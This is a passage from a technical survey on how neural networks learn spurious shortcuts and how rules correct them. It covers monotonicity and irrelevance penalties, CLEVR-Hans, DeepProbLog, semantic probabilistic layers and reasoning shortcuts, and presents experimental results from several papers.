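Networks sometimes learn the effect of a relevant feature in the wrong direction. Ross and colleagues describe a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia. Hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so their outcomes in the data were better. Asthma does raise the medical risk, so making the model ignore it would be the wrong correction. A monotonicity rule can instead require that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Under such a rule, if two patients differ only in the named feature, the output for the patient with more of it must be at least as high.

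An irrelevance rule requires the slope of the output with respect to a feature to be zero, while a monotonicity rule requires it to be zero or positive. The corresponding penalties are slope² and max(0, −slope)². A slope of −0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 under either rule. A slope of +0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 under the irrelevance rule and zero under the monotonicity rule.

*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) penalizes slopes at the training points. *DIM* (2025) sorts the examples by the feature and adds up squared violations along that order. Neither penalty guarantees that the rule holds for a new input.

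Other methods guarantee that a model's output never falls when a named feature rises. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) limits every slope of a network g(x) to between −λ and λ, then adds λ times each named feature to its output, so the total slope for those features is never negative. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) search for pairs of inputs that break the rule and add them to training. A separate procedure enforces the rule when the network makes a prediction.

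A monotonicity rule blocks a shortcut only if the shortcut pushes the prediction in the direction the rule forbids. The rule "A drain must never lower the predicted risk" would not block the drain shortcut, because that shortcut raises the predicted risk. The asthma penalty would stop acting once the slope reached zero, so the network might end up treating asthma as having no effect on risk. In the heart-disease test by Seo and colleagues, the blood-pressure rule that reduced errors after a designed shift was a monotonicity rule.

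### Why a pixel mask cannot express "ignore the colour"

A mask works when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image, as a drain or a grey square does, but not when it shares pixels with the true feature. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate this with digits whose colour predicts the label in the training images but not in the test images. A standard image network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the network highlighted the digit, which is also where the true feature is. Masking those pixels would forbid the network to use the digit's shape as well as its colour.

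One solution is to split the model in two. The first part recognises the objects in an image and writes them into a table, with one row per object and entries for its shape, size, colour, material and position. The second part predicts the class from the table. Because "grey" has its own entry, a user can write a single rule that marks it as irrelevant for every object in every image, instead of drawing a mask on each image.

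The user can mark entries that should not matter (negative feedback) or entries that should (positive feedback). For negative feedback, the loss penalises the squared gradients for the marked entries, as in the method of Ross and colleagues. For positive feedback, the program calculates each entry's importance by multiplying its value by its average gradient along a path from an empty table to the actual one. The loss is the mean squared difference between these importances and the user's feedback.

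### The CLEVR-Hans experiment

To test the method, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The smaller version has three classes:

| Class | What makes the label true | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The cube is always grey | The cube has a random colour |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
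| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No shortcut | No shortcut |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. A larger version has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. Both versions use a shifted test set that removes known shortcuts, which tests the claim about rules far more directly than a random split can.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random starts.

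| Model | Three classes: validation | Test | Seven classes: validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Plain network, corrected by pixel masks | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neural-symbolic model, no feedback | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neural-symbolic model, corrected by rules | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The neural-symbolic model without feedback still lost 17 points on the three-class test, so describing a scene in symbols was not enough to prevent reliance on shortcuts. Its lead over the plain network also comes partly from extra data, because its object recogniser had learned from labelled scenes without these shortcuts. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same recogniser. Rules added 9.6 points on three classes, about three times the standard deviation across runs, and 4.0 points on seven. However,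 the corrected model also started with a learning rate ten times as high, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain.

The 91.3% result used rules that completely and correctly defined the classes. A user who could supply such rules would hardly need to train the second part of the model. In a more realistic test, the only feedback was "never use grey". Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

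Since the classes are the same size, these averages imply that accuracy on classes 2 and 3 fell from about 96% to about 83%. The new rule may have caused this drop by preventing the network from using colour to rule out class 1. Images in classes 2 and 3 can also contain a large cube, and a network that expects the cube in class 1 to be grey can rule out that class when the cube is another colour.

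Group balancing would not have worked here, because the training set has no class 1 image with a cube of another colour. An irrelevance rule does not require such examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give this as a reason to prefer masks in medical imaging, where some groups may have few or no examples.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

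An irrelevance rule requires the user to know the shortcut in advance. Ross and colleagues partly address this by training a network, marking the inputs with the largest gradients, and training another network not to rely on them. On Decoy MNIST, where grey squares are the shortcut, the second network reached normal test accuracy although nobody had marked the squares by hand. When the process was repeated, a later network used the squares again, so an expert still has to inspect the networks and choose one.

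Another approach clusters heat maps, in the hope that images on which the network uses a shortcut will fall into the same cluster. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that this worked reliably only when the shortcut was background brightness. When the shortcut for "blond hair" was gender, the clusters often reflected background colour instead.

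The same study tested a more interactive method, counterfactual knowledge distillation. A program edits an image just enough to change the network's answer, and an expert judges whether the true label has changed too. If it has not, the edit has exposed a shortcut, and the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. However, one of the study's two authors had helped develop it, and the "expert" was a second network trained on data without the shortcut.

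### What gradients can miss

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, but a drain is either present or absent. Suppose x is 0 without a drain and 1 with one, and the network's score contains the term 3x² − 2x³. The slope of this term is 6x − 6x², which is zero at both 0 and 1, even though the term rises from 0 to 1. The gradient penalty would be zero on every training image while the network continued to use the drain. In the two-class formula above, g is also zero whenever p is 0.5, so the penalty has no effect when the network is undecided.

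Heo and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that zero slopes at the training points prevent reliance on a feature elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can also weaken its response to useful features. They propose searching during training for the change to the marked pixels that most increases the loss, and requiring the network to answer correctly despite that change.

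The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and photographs of skin lesions.

| Method | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case pixel changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both together | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

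The comparison with group DRO is informative only for skin lesions. For digits and leaves, the groups were the classes, so balancing them could not remove the correlation between label and shortcut. Heo and colleagues also acknowledge that masks provide more information than group labels.

In the skin images, the shortcut is a coloured patch that appears in about half of the harmless cases and in none of the cancers. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered recall for cancer from 79.6% to 63.2%. The average of the two fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. The network relied less on a missing patch as a sign of cancer, but was no better at telling cancers from harmless lesions without patches. Combining both methods gave 69.6% accuracy on harmless images without a patch and 70.4% recall for cancer, a slightly better average than ordinary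 training but a lower recall.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing one shortcut can expose errors it had masked. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this with a model that adds up each feature's evidence for or against the correct answer and is right when the total is positive. Suppose a bird's shape contributes 2, the background 1.5 and a watermark 3. A misleading background or watermark subtracts the same amount instead.

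| Misleading features | Total | Total after removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5 |
| Background | 3.5 | 5 |
| Watermark | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both | −2.5 | −1 |

The correction introduces an error when only the watermark is misleading, because the model still relies on the watermark as much as before but the background no longer helps to outweigh it. The worst case improves from −2.5 to −1, which is still an error.

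Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Alavi trained a network on images with swapped backgrounds, which has the same aim as an irrelevance rule but does not use gradients. Accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

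A broad rule such as "prefer the features that experts know to be causes" can penalise unknown causes as well as shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study penalties on the weights of all features not known to be causes in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* Suppose an unknown cause should have a weight of 2 and a shortcut always has the same value as that cause. A penalty on absolute weights is 2 whether the network uses only the cause, only the shortcut or half of each, so the network may end up using only the shortcut. A penalty on squared weights is 4 if the network uses only one of them and 2 if it uses half of each, so it encourages an even split. Hong and colleagues prove that squared penalties can reduce reliance on the shortcut, but these penalties also shrink the weights of real causes.

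### Comparisons with group balancing

Alavi also compared edited images with methods that use group labels. In UrbanCars, the third task in the table, both the background and a second object beside the car are shortcuts. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 |
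| Last-layer retraining | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 |
| Exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Edits by an image generator | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 |

Exact edits did best, but they were possible only because the experimenters had assembled these images from separate parts. When a program proposed the shortcuts and a generator edited finished images, the results were worse than those of both group methods. Between 14% and 43% of the accepted edits actually changed the background.

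Incorrect edits can also reduce accuracy. The network was trained to ignore only the background. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird itself but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy in the watermark test fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. An expert who marks a true feature as irrelevant might cause a similar drop.

Rules have a clearer advantage when there are several shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that each additional shortcut divides the data into smaller groups. Four yes/no shortcuts and two classes make 32 groups, but a user would need to write only four rules. Alavi tested this with 8,000 training photographs of cats and dogs and four artificial shortcuts, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. A training set of this size would contain, on average, 0.05 images in which all four shortcuts were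 misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with group DRO, 43.6% with last-layer retraining and 71.3% with exact edits.

The closest comparison for medical images is in the reproducibility study, which tested a gradient penalty on concepts. The method finds the direction in which the network's internal features differ between images with and without the shortcut, then penalises how steeply the output changes in that direction. This allows a rule such as "ignore the hospital's staining colour" without a separate table of objects, but it requires shortcut labels, as group balancing does.

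Most of the training sets had 800 images, with eight in each small group. The concept penalty had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO in seven of nine tests, tied in one and did worse in one. On tissue images from two hospitals, it reached 68.7% to group DRO's 53.9% when both classes had a small group, but 54.9% to group DRO's 75.6% when only one did. It also beat last-layer retraining in six of the nine tests, but last-layer retraining had to reuse training images that the network had usually already fitted perfectly.

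These results are unstable. On images of simple artificial squares, the concept penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% with shortcut labels from the clustering program and 53.6% with the true labels, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. The validation sets contained only two images from each small group, so the choice of settings depended largely on luck.

There is less evidence on text. Alavi trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common verbal shortcuts fail. Training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Selecting the rewrites by looking for shortcuts in the model's mistakes gave only 62.8%, so identifying the shortcut first did not help in this case.

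## Answers computed through rules

Penalising rule violations during training does not guarantee that the trained network's outputs will satisfy the rules. In a stricter design, the network recognises only the concepts used in the rules, such as the digit in an image, and a logic program derives the label from them.

### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language for such systems, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) describe more fully in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. Their main example uses MNIST digits. Each training example is a pair of images whose only label is their sum, so an image of a 1 and an image of a 2 come with the label 3. In simplified notation, the program is:

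```
digit(image, n)         has a probability that a neural network supplies, for n = 0 to 9
sum(image1, image2, z)  if  digit(image1, n1) and digit(image2, n2) and z = n1 + n2
```

To find the probability that the sum is 3, the program lists the pairs of digits that add up to 3 and adds their probabilities:

P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0)

Here p₁(i) is the network's probability that the first image shows the digit i, and p₂(i) is the same for the second image. Suppose that for the first image, a half-trained network gives the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives 7 a probability of 0.2. For the second image, it gives 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and 7 again gets 0.2.

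| First digit | Second digit | Probability of the pair | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.24, so the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.43. The calculation uses only additions and multiplications, so backpropagation can pass through it to the digit network. The gradient with respect to the raw score for a digit is the digit's probability minus its share of the total. For the first image, the gradient for "1" is 0.5 − 0.83 = −0.33, so gradient descent raises that score. For "7", which cannot be part of a sum of 3, the gradient is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, so gradient descent lowers that score.

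The shares replace the label y in the usual gradient, p − y, so the network in effect learns from a rough label for each digit, derived from the sum. Some sums leave more doubt about the digits than others. A sum of 0 leaves none, because both digits must be 0.

### Shortcuts that the program blocks

A network that maps a pair of images directly to one of the 19 possible sums can use any feature of the pair for its prediction. If a 3 appears only with a 5 in the training data, the network can learn that a 3 means a sum of 8, and will then answer 8 for a 3 and a 4. DeepProbLog cannot represent this shortcut because its digit network processes one image at a time, and the images affect the sum only through the digit probabilities. If the digit network has learned to recognise a 5 from other pairs, such as two 5s labelled 10, the label 8 on a pair containing a 5 implies that the other image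 is a 3.

The design does not prevent the digit network from learning spurious correlations. If every 3 in the training data is red, the network can recognise 3s by their colour. When this causes it to misread a digit, the program applies the addition rule correctly to the wrong digit.

Reliance on spurious correlations is harder to prevent with X-rays, because a network that detects a thin white line normally receives the whole image, including any chest drain. If it is trained only on the diagnosis, and drains always accompany the disease, it may learn to report a white line whenever the image contains a drain. Cropping out the drain or training the network on labels for the white line itself could prevent this.

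### New pairs and longer numbers

There are 100 ordered pairs of digits but only ten digits. Once the network recognises each digit, the program gives the right sum even for pairs that never occurred together in training. The same network can also be used for longer numbers if the program is changed to add them.

Manhaeve and colleagues tested the second claim but did not withhold particular pairs. They compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that maps the images directly to the sum. The table shows the percentage of sums each system got right on new images.

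| Training images | One-digit numbers: direct network | DeepProbLog | Two-digit numbers: direct network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| 6,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 | 1.3 | 87.2 |
| 600 | 23.6 | 67.2 | 0.8 | 72.7 |

The rule helps most when data are scarce, but DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs when trained on 600 images of one-digit numbers.

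A digit network trained only on one-digit sums got 93.4% of two-digit sums right, about what its single-digit errors would predict. Its 97.2% accuracy on one-digit sums, which have two images each, implies that it reads about 98.6% of digits correctly. At that rate, it would read all four digits of a two-digit sum correctly 94.5% of the time. The program applies its rule equally well to longer numbers, but the network has more chances to misread a digit.

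### Output layers that make violations impossible

In some tasks, the network has to output many linked labels, and the rules state only which combinations are possible. Semantic loss discourages forbidden combinations during training. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that gives them a probability of zero:

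p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here y is a complete combination of labels, and q is the probability the network assigns to it. c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, so dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

Take the emergency patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, to whom a network gave 0.9 for "lung edge visible" and 0.1 for "pneumothorax". The rule is that a visible edge implies a pneumothorax. If q treats the two labels as independent, the layer works as follows:

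| Combination | q | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and pneumothorax | 0.09 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Edge only | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax only | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 1 | 0.47 |

The layer removes the contradiction but leaves a tie between the right answer and "neither". Like a rule penalty, it also does not stop the network from relying on drains for both labels, and a network that did so would output "neither" for this patient.

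Ahmed and colleagues also let q learn links between labels from data, which semantic loss cannot do. They tested the layer on finding the shortest path through a small grid, predicting how people rank types of sushi, and finding the cheapest route across maps from the video game Warcraft II. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that were entirely correct, and the second is the percentage that obeyed the rules.

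| Task | Ordinary output layer | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 5.6 / 7.0 | 28.5 / 75.2 | 37.6 / 100 |
| Sushi ranking | 1.0 / 2.7 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 20.8 / 100 |
| Game maps | 55.0 / 56.9 | 59.4 / 61.2 | 78.2 / 100 |

The new layer always obeyed the rules and gave correct answers more often, but on the small grid, 62% of its valid paths were not the shortest. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these gains do not show whether the layer helps under distribution shift.

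### Learning the rules along with the network

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested rule-based answers under distribution shift without supplying the rules. Its method, NToC, represents the rules as a circuit of additions and multiplications that at first allows every combination of concepts and answers. NToC repeatedly splits parts of the circuit into narrower cases and deletes those that the training examples rarely support. Between rounds of splitting and deleting, it trains the network and adjusts the weights of the remaining rules.

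If the rules are too permissive, the network could satisfy them by classifying every image as a 0. NToC therefore trains the network so that the correct answer fits the rules better than any other answer.

The first task was to add three-digit numbers in training and numbers of up to 20 digits in testing. The second was to predict the best next move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pillars and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The best move depends on comparing the top disks, however many disks the puzzle has. The models trained on puzzles with five disks, and the tests used seven or nine disks, longer sequences of moves, or both.

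The baselines were an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and a DNC, a network with a separate memory. The comparison also included DeepProbLog, which was given the true rules. Every model first trained on a few simpler examples, such as 100 single digits for the addition task. The table shows the percentage of sequences with no errors.

| Model | Addition, 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Hanoi, more disks | Longer sequences | Both |
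|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 81.6 | 61.1 | 35.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| DNC | 87.6 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 94.6 | 65.4 |
| NToC | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 86.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 |
| DeepProbLog, true rules | 89.7 | 80.9 | timed out | 89.0 | 96.7 | 88.4 |

NToC clearly beat both neural baselines when the number of disks changed, but it matched the DNC when only the sequences were longer. Liu and colleagues write that NToC beat all baselines on the Hanoi tasks. However, DeepProbLog, which had the true rules, did better on all three, so having the rules was still an advantage there.

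The steep falls in accuracy on long additions are limited evidence about the rules, because longer sums give a model more chances to misread a digit. Adding two 20-digit numbers means reading 40 images, and one mistake usually makes the sum wrong. NToC's results imply an error rate of about 0.9% per digit at every length, and the DNC's imply about 1.3% to 1.4%, so the DNC's rate also hardly changed. All the models processed the numbers column by column, which already gave the neural baselines much of the structure they needed for longer sums.

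### From no rules to a full rule set

An expert often knows part of a rule. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, let the expert put alternatives in square brackets, from which training chooses one. This line stands for four possible rules:

```
[a, b] and [c, d] and not e
```

A rule without brackets is fixed. An expert who is unsure of some rules can pair each of them with "true", which has no effect, so that training keeps only the useful ones. Someone with no rules can put every feature in the brackets.

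Each alternative has a weight between 0 and 1, and exactly one weight in each pair of brackets is above 0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The value of the choice between a and b is therefore:

max(min(weight of a, a), min(weight of b, b))

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and the truth values are 0.7 for a and 0 for b. Minimum and maximum give 0.6, which rounds to "true", as does the truth value of the chosen statement a. The product version of fuzzy logic would give 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to "false". With minimum and maximum, the rule that a user extracts always gives the same yes/no answers as the trained model. The rules that MofN extracted from KBANN networks only approximated those networks.

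Bizzaro and Daniele varied how much knowledge an expert gave the model on an artificial task, predicting wildfire risk from a simulated aerial photograph and seven facts such as wind and humidity. The true answer depends on three rules, which they mixed with 12 plausible but wrong ones. The image network had to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation from the risk label alone. Over 20 runs, the model learned better the more the expert had specified. Whenever it had to choose rules, it also outperformed an older rule learner they had adapted for the comparison.

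Without any expert rules, the method had an average F1 score of 0.85 on 12 tabular data sets, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. Most of the gap came from two data sets with 18 and 26 classes. On a version of noughts and crosses in which MNIST digits stood for the symbols, its extracted rules scored 0.99 and were exactly right in 4 of 30 runs.

None of these tests involved a distribution shift. Training selects the alternatives that best fit the labels, so a rule that encodes a shortcut could remain, as with KBANN.

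### Vision-language models as recognisers

Training a recogniser from scratch may be unnecessary now that general vision-language models can describe an image in words. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) introduces VLC, a method that prompts such a model to name the concepts in an image, then passes its answer to a circuit that applies the given rule.

The three tasks were to add two numbers, compute the XOR of a row of 0s and 1s (which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd), and check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. Training images contained three objects or two three-digit numbers, and the shifted tests used five and seven objects or digits per number. The baselines used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and received the rule in words. In one baseline, Prism, the model described the image and a separate language model applied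 the rule. The table shows accuracy in percent for sizes three, five and seven.

| Method | Addition | XOR | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on answers | 79.7 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 99.8 / 46.6 / 52.0 | 100 / 64.3 / 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 / 46.2 / 30.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 / 50.5 | 58.3 / 55.1 / 56.4 |
| VLC, no fine-tuning | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |
| VLC, fine-tuned on concepts | 86.5 / 68.3 / 53.1 | 99.8 / 90.5 / 83.8 | 100 / 99.2 / 97.4 |

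The model fine-tuned on answers was almost perfect at XOR with three digits but no better than guessing with five. The last row used concept labels, but VLC also did better on every shifted test without them. Prism's low scores are less informative because its prompt told the language model to answer without explanation, which kept it from working through the digits in writing.

The size of VLC's advantage over fine-tuning on answers depends on the model. With the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, fine-tuning on answers reached 95.3% and 97.7% on the larger shape-and-colour tests, close to VLC's 97.8% and 98.0%. On seven-digit addition, it reached 13.5%, compared with 78.7% for VLC.

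When Chen and colleagues instead changed the objects' appearance, the rule could not make up for poor recognition. On unfamiliar shapes, VLC fell to 80.6% even after fine-tuning on concepts, though it still did better than the model fine-tuned on answers, which scored 72.9%.

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) includes a much stronger neural baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5. The method uses a vision-language model to list the objects and properties in 20 labelled images, then searches for the short logical rule that best separates the two classes. On tasks made from the CLEVR-Hans scenes, GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 65.0%. A version without extended reasoning, combined with the rule search, scored 68.3% and used about a twelfth as many tokens.

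Both percentages come from single runs and are consistent with a test set of 60 images, so the difference may be only two images. The comparison also does not show which method better resists shortcuts, because the rules come from the same few examples that GPT-5 received.

Readable rules did make shortcuts easier to correct. Wüst and colleagues inspected the rules found with another model, Qwen3-VL, and noticed that some wrongly used the colours red and gold. Removing these two words from the list of available properties raised accuracy by 13.3 points. Deleting a word applies an irrelevance rule, like "never use grey", without retraining a network.

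### The costs of exact inference and exact rules

Exact inference has to account for every combination of concepts that could produce an answer. Thirty yes/no concepts have more than a billion combinations, but a compiler can often avoid listing them all. When two 20-digit numbers are added, for example, each column affects the next only through the carry, so the compiler needs to consider only 200 cases per column (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry). That is 4,000 cases in total, instead of 10^40 combinations.

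The savings depend on the rules and how they are written. DeepProbLog timed out on the 20-digit test, and Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit size of 10^10 for routes on the game maps. In a simplified poker game, Manhaeve and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds per example to prepare the circuit and 0.05 seconds to evaluate it. They reduce preparation time by reusing circuits, so one-digit addition needs only 19, one for each sum.

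VLC avoids the problem by passing on only the model's best reading of the image. But the recogniser then cannot learn through the rule from errors in the answer, so improving it requires concept labels.

Fixed rules must also be correct. The promoter rules matched none of the 53 promoters. KBANN could loosen them, but a logic program that applied them exactly would find no promoters, even if it read the DNA perfectly. In a semantic probabilistic layer, a rule that wrongly excludes the true answer gives that answer a probability of zero, and training cannot change this.

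A program can allow for exceptions if its author expects them. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the sums in the training data with random numbers and added a rule that a label may be random, with a probability learned in training. The program estimated this probability at 80.3% and reached 73.2% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 46.4% without the extra rule and 8.8% for the direct network. However, these errors were random, so the result may not extend to spurious correlations, which are systematic.

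Writing exact rules can be hard to automate. Chen and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter language model to turn descriptions of their tasks into formulas. The formulas agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs for XOR, but on 51% for a set of traffic rules. A stronger model might do better, but even a small error in a formula can affect many answers.

Most of the evidence comes from handwritten digits, puzzles and computer-generated scenes, where the concepts are few and the rules are known. The traffic rules are used in a more realistic test, where a system must decide from a dashcam image whether a car may go forward, stop, or turn left or right. The shifted test set contains different combinations of permitted actions. After fine-tuning on concepts, VLC had the highest accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test sets. But the vision-language model identified all 21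 concepts correctly in only 37% of the ordinary images and 32% of the shifted images.

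## Correct answers from wrong concepts

When a logic program computes the answer, the label follows from the concepts that the network predicts, but the program cannot check whether those concepts match what is in the image. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that satisfies the rules and predicts every training label correctly while giving the concepts the wrong meanings. The network looks accurate, but its explanations are false, and it may fail when the rules or the combinations of concepts change.

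### Reading every 0 as a 1

Suppose each input is a pair of images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and the rule labels a pair "yes" if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Suppose also that the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The last two columns apply the same readings to a new rule, "both bits are 1".

| True bits | Reported bits | Exactly one: true label | Exactly one: computed label | Both: true label | Both: computed label |
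|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no | yes | no |

Under the first rule, the network is wrong about every bit and right about every label. Under the second, it misses every true "yes".

More data would not help, because the table already contains every possible pair. The training loss is also the same for both readings. If p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities that the bits are 1, the probability of "exactly one" is p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. Replacing each p with 1 − p leaves this unchanged, so the reading the network learns depends on its random starting weights.

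This failure can occur even when the two bits are independent and equally common, so it doesn't require a spurious correlation. But a spurious correlation can also produce a reasoning shortcut, as when a network predicts a white line whenever it detects a chest drain.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. If the network is then used in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian.

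### Counting the unintended solutions

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count reasoning shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an example, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network predicts every training label correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The number of solutions is the number of mappings α that meet this condition. The correct mapping always meets it, and any other mapping that does is a reasoning shortcut. The argument assumes that each image shows its concepts unambiguously and that the concepts determine the label.

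Suppose the training data contain every combination and the network reads all the images of an example together. If n combinations share a label, the network can output any of the n for each of them, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. Multiplying these over the labels gives the total number of mappings that give correct labels. In the two-bit task, each label has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which 15 are wrong. For the sum of two digits, there are more than 10⁷⁸ mappings.

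Four things affect the count:

- The rules determine how many combinations share a label.
- The training data determine how many combinations the mapping has to get right. Suppose the rule is "pneumothorax if white line and blank area", and every training image shows both signs or neither. A network that reports a white line on every image then still gets every diagnosis right, because the blank area alone decides.
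- The architecture determines which mappings the network can represent. If the same network reads each digit separately, two images of a digit c must add up to 2c, so it has to read c correctly.
- The loss can include terms that rule out mappings the labels allow.

Marconato and colleagues use a task with three bits, in which the label says whether the number of 1s is odd. Each label then has four combinations. Their formulas give these counts:

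| Added to the labels and rules | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 |
| Reconstruction of the input from the concepts | 576 |
| Concept labels for half of the combinations | 256 |
| Reconstruction and these concept labels | 4 |
| One network that reads each bit separately | 1 |

Reading each bit separately removes every shortcut here because three swapped bits give the wrong label. With two bits, the swap would survive.

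Switching to another neural-symbolic method does not remove these solutions. Marconato and colleagues prove that a mapping that predicts every label correctly in DeepProbLog also achieves the best possible value of the semantic loss and of the fuzzy truth score in logic tensor networks.

### Label scores and concept scores

Marconato and colleagues first tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks on data that contained every combination. They trained with each method until 30 networks predicted the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, every network had learned a reasoning shortcut. On addition, 83% to 100% had, depending on the method. When they made the networks process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut. The standard DeepProbLog addition program already processes digits separately.

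Their second test, MNIST-EvenOdd, shows what happens when combinations are missing. It contains only these sums, in either order:

```
0 + 6 = 6     2 + 8 = 10     4 + 6 = 10     4 + 8 = 12
1 + 5 = 6     3 + 7 = 10     1 + 9 = 10     3 + 9 = 12
```

A network can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get every sum in the first row right. In fact, once it has settled on a reading for the 6, the sums fix its readings of the other even digits, and six choices keep them all between 0 and 9. The second row also allows six, so there are 36 mappings in all, even though the network reads each digit separately. (The paper gives 49, which appears to be a slip.)

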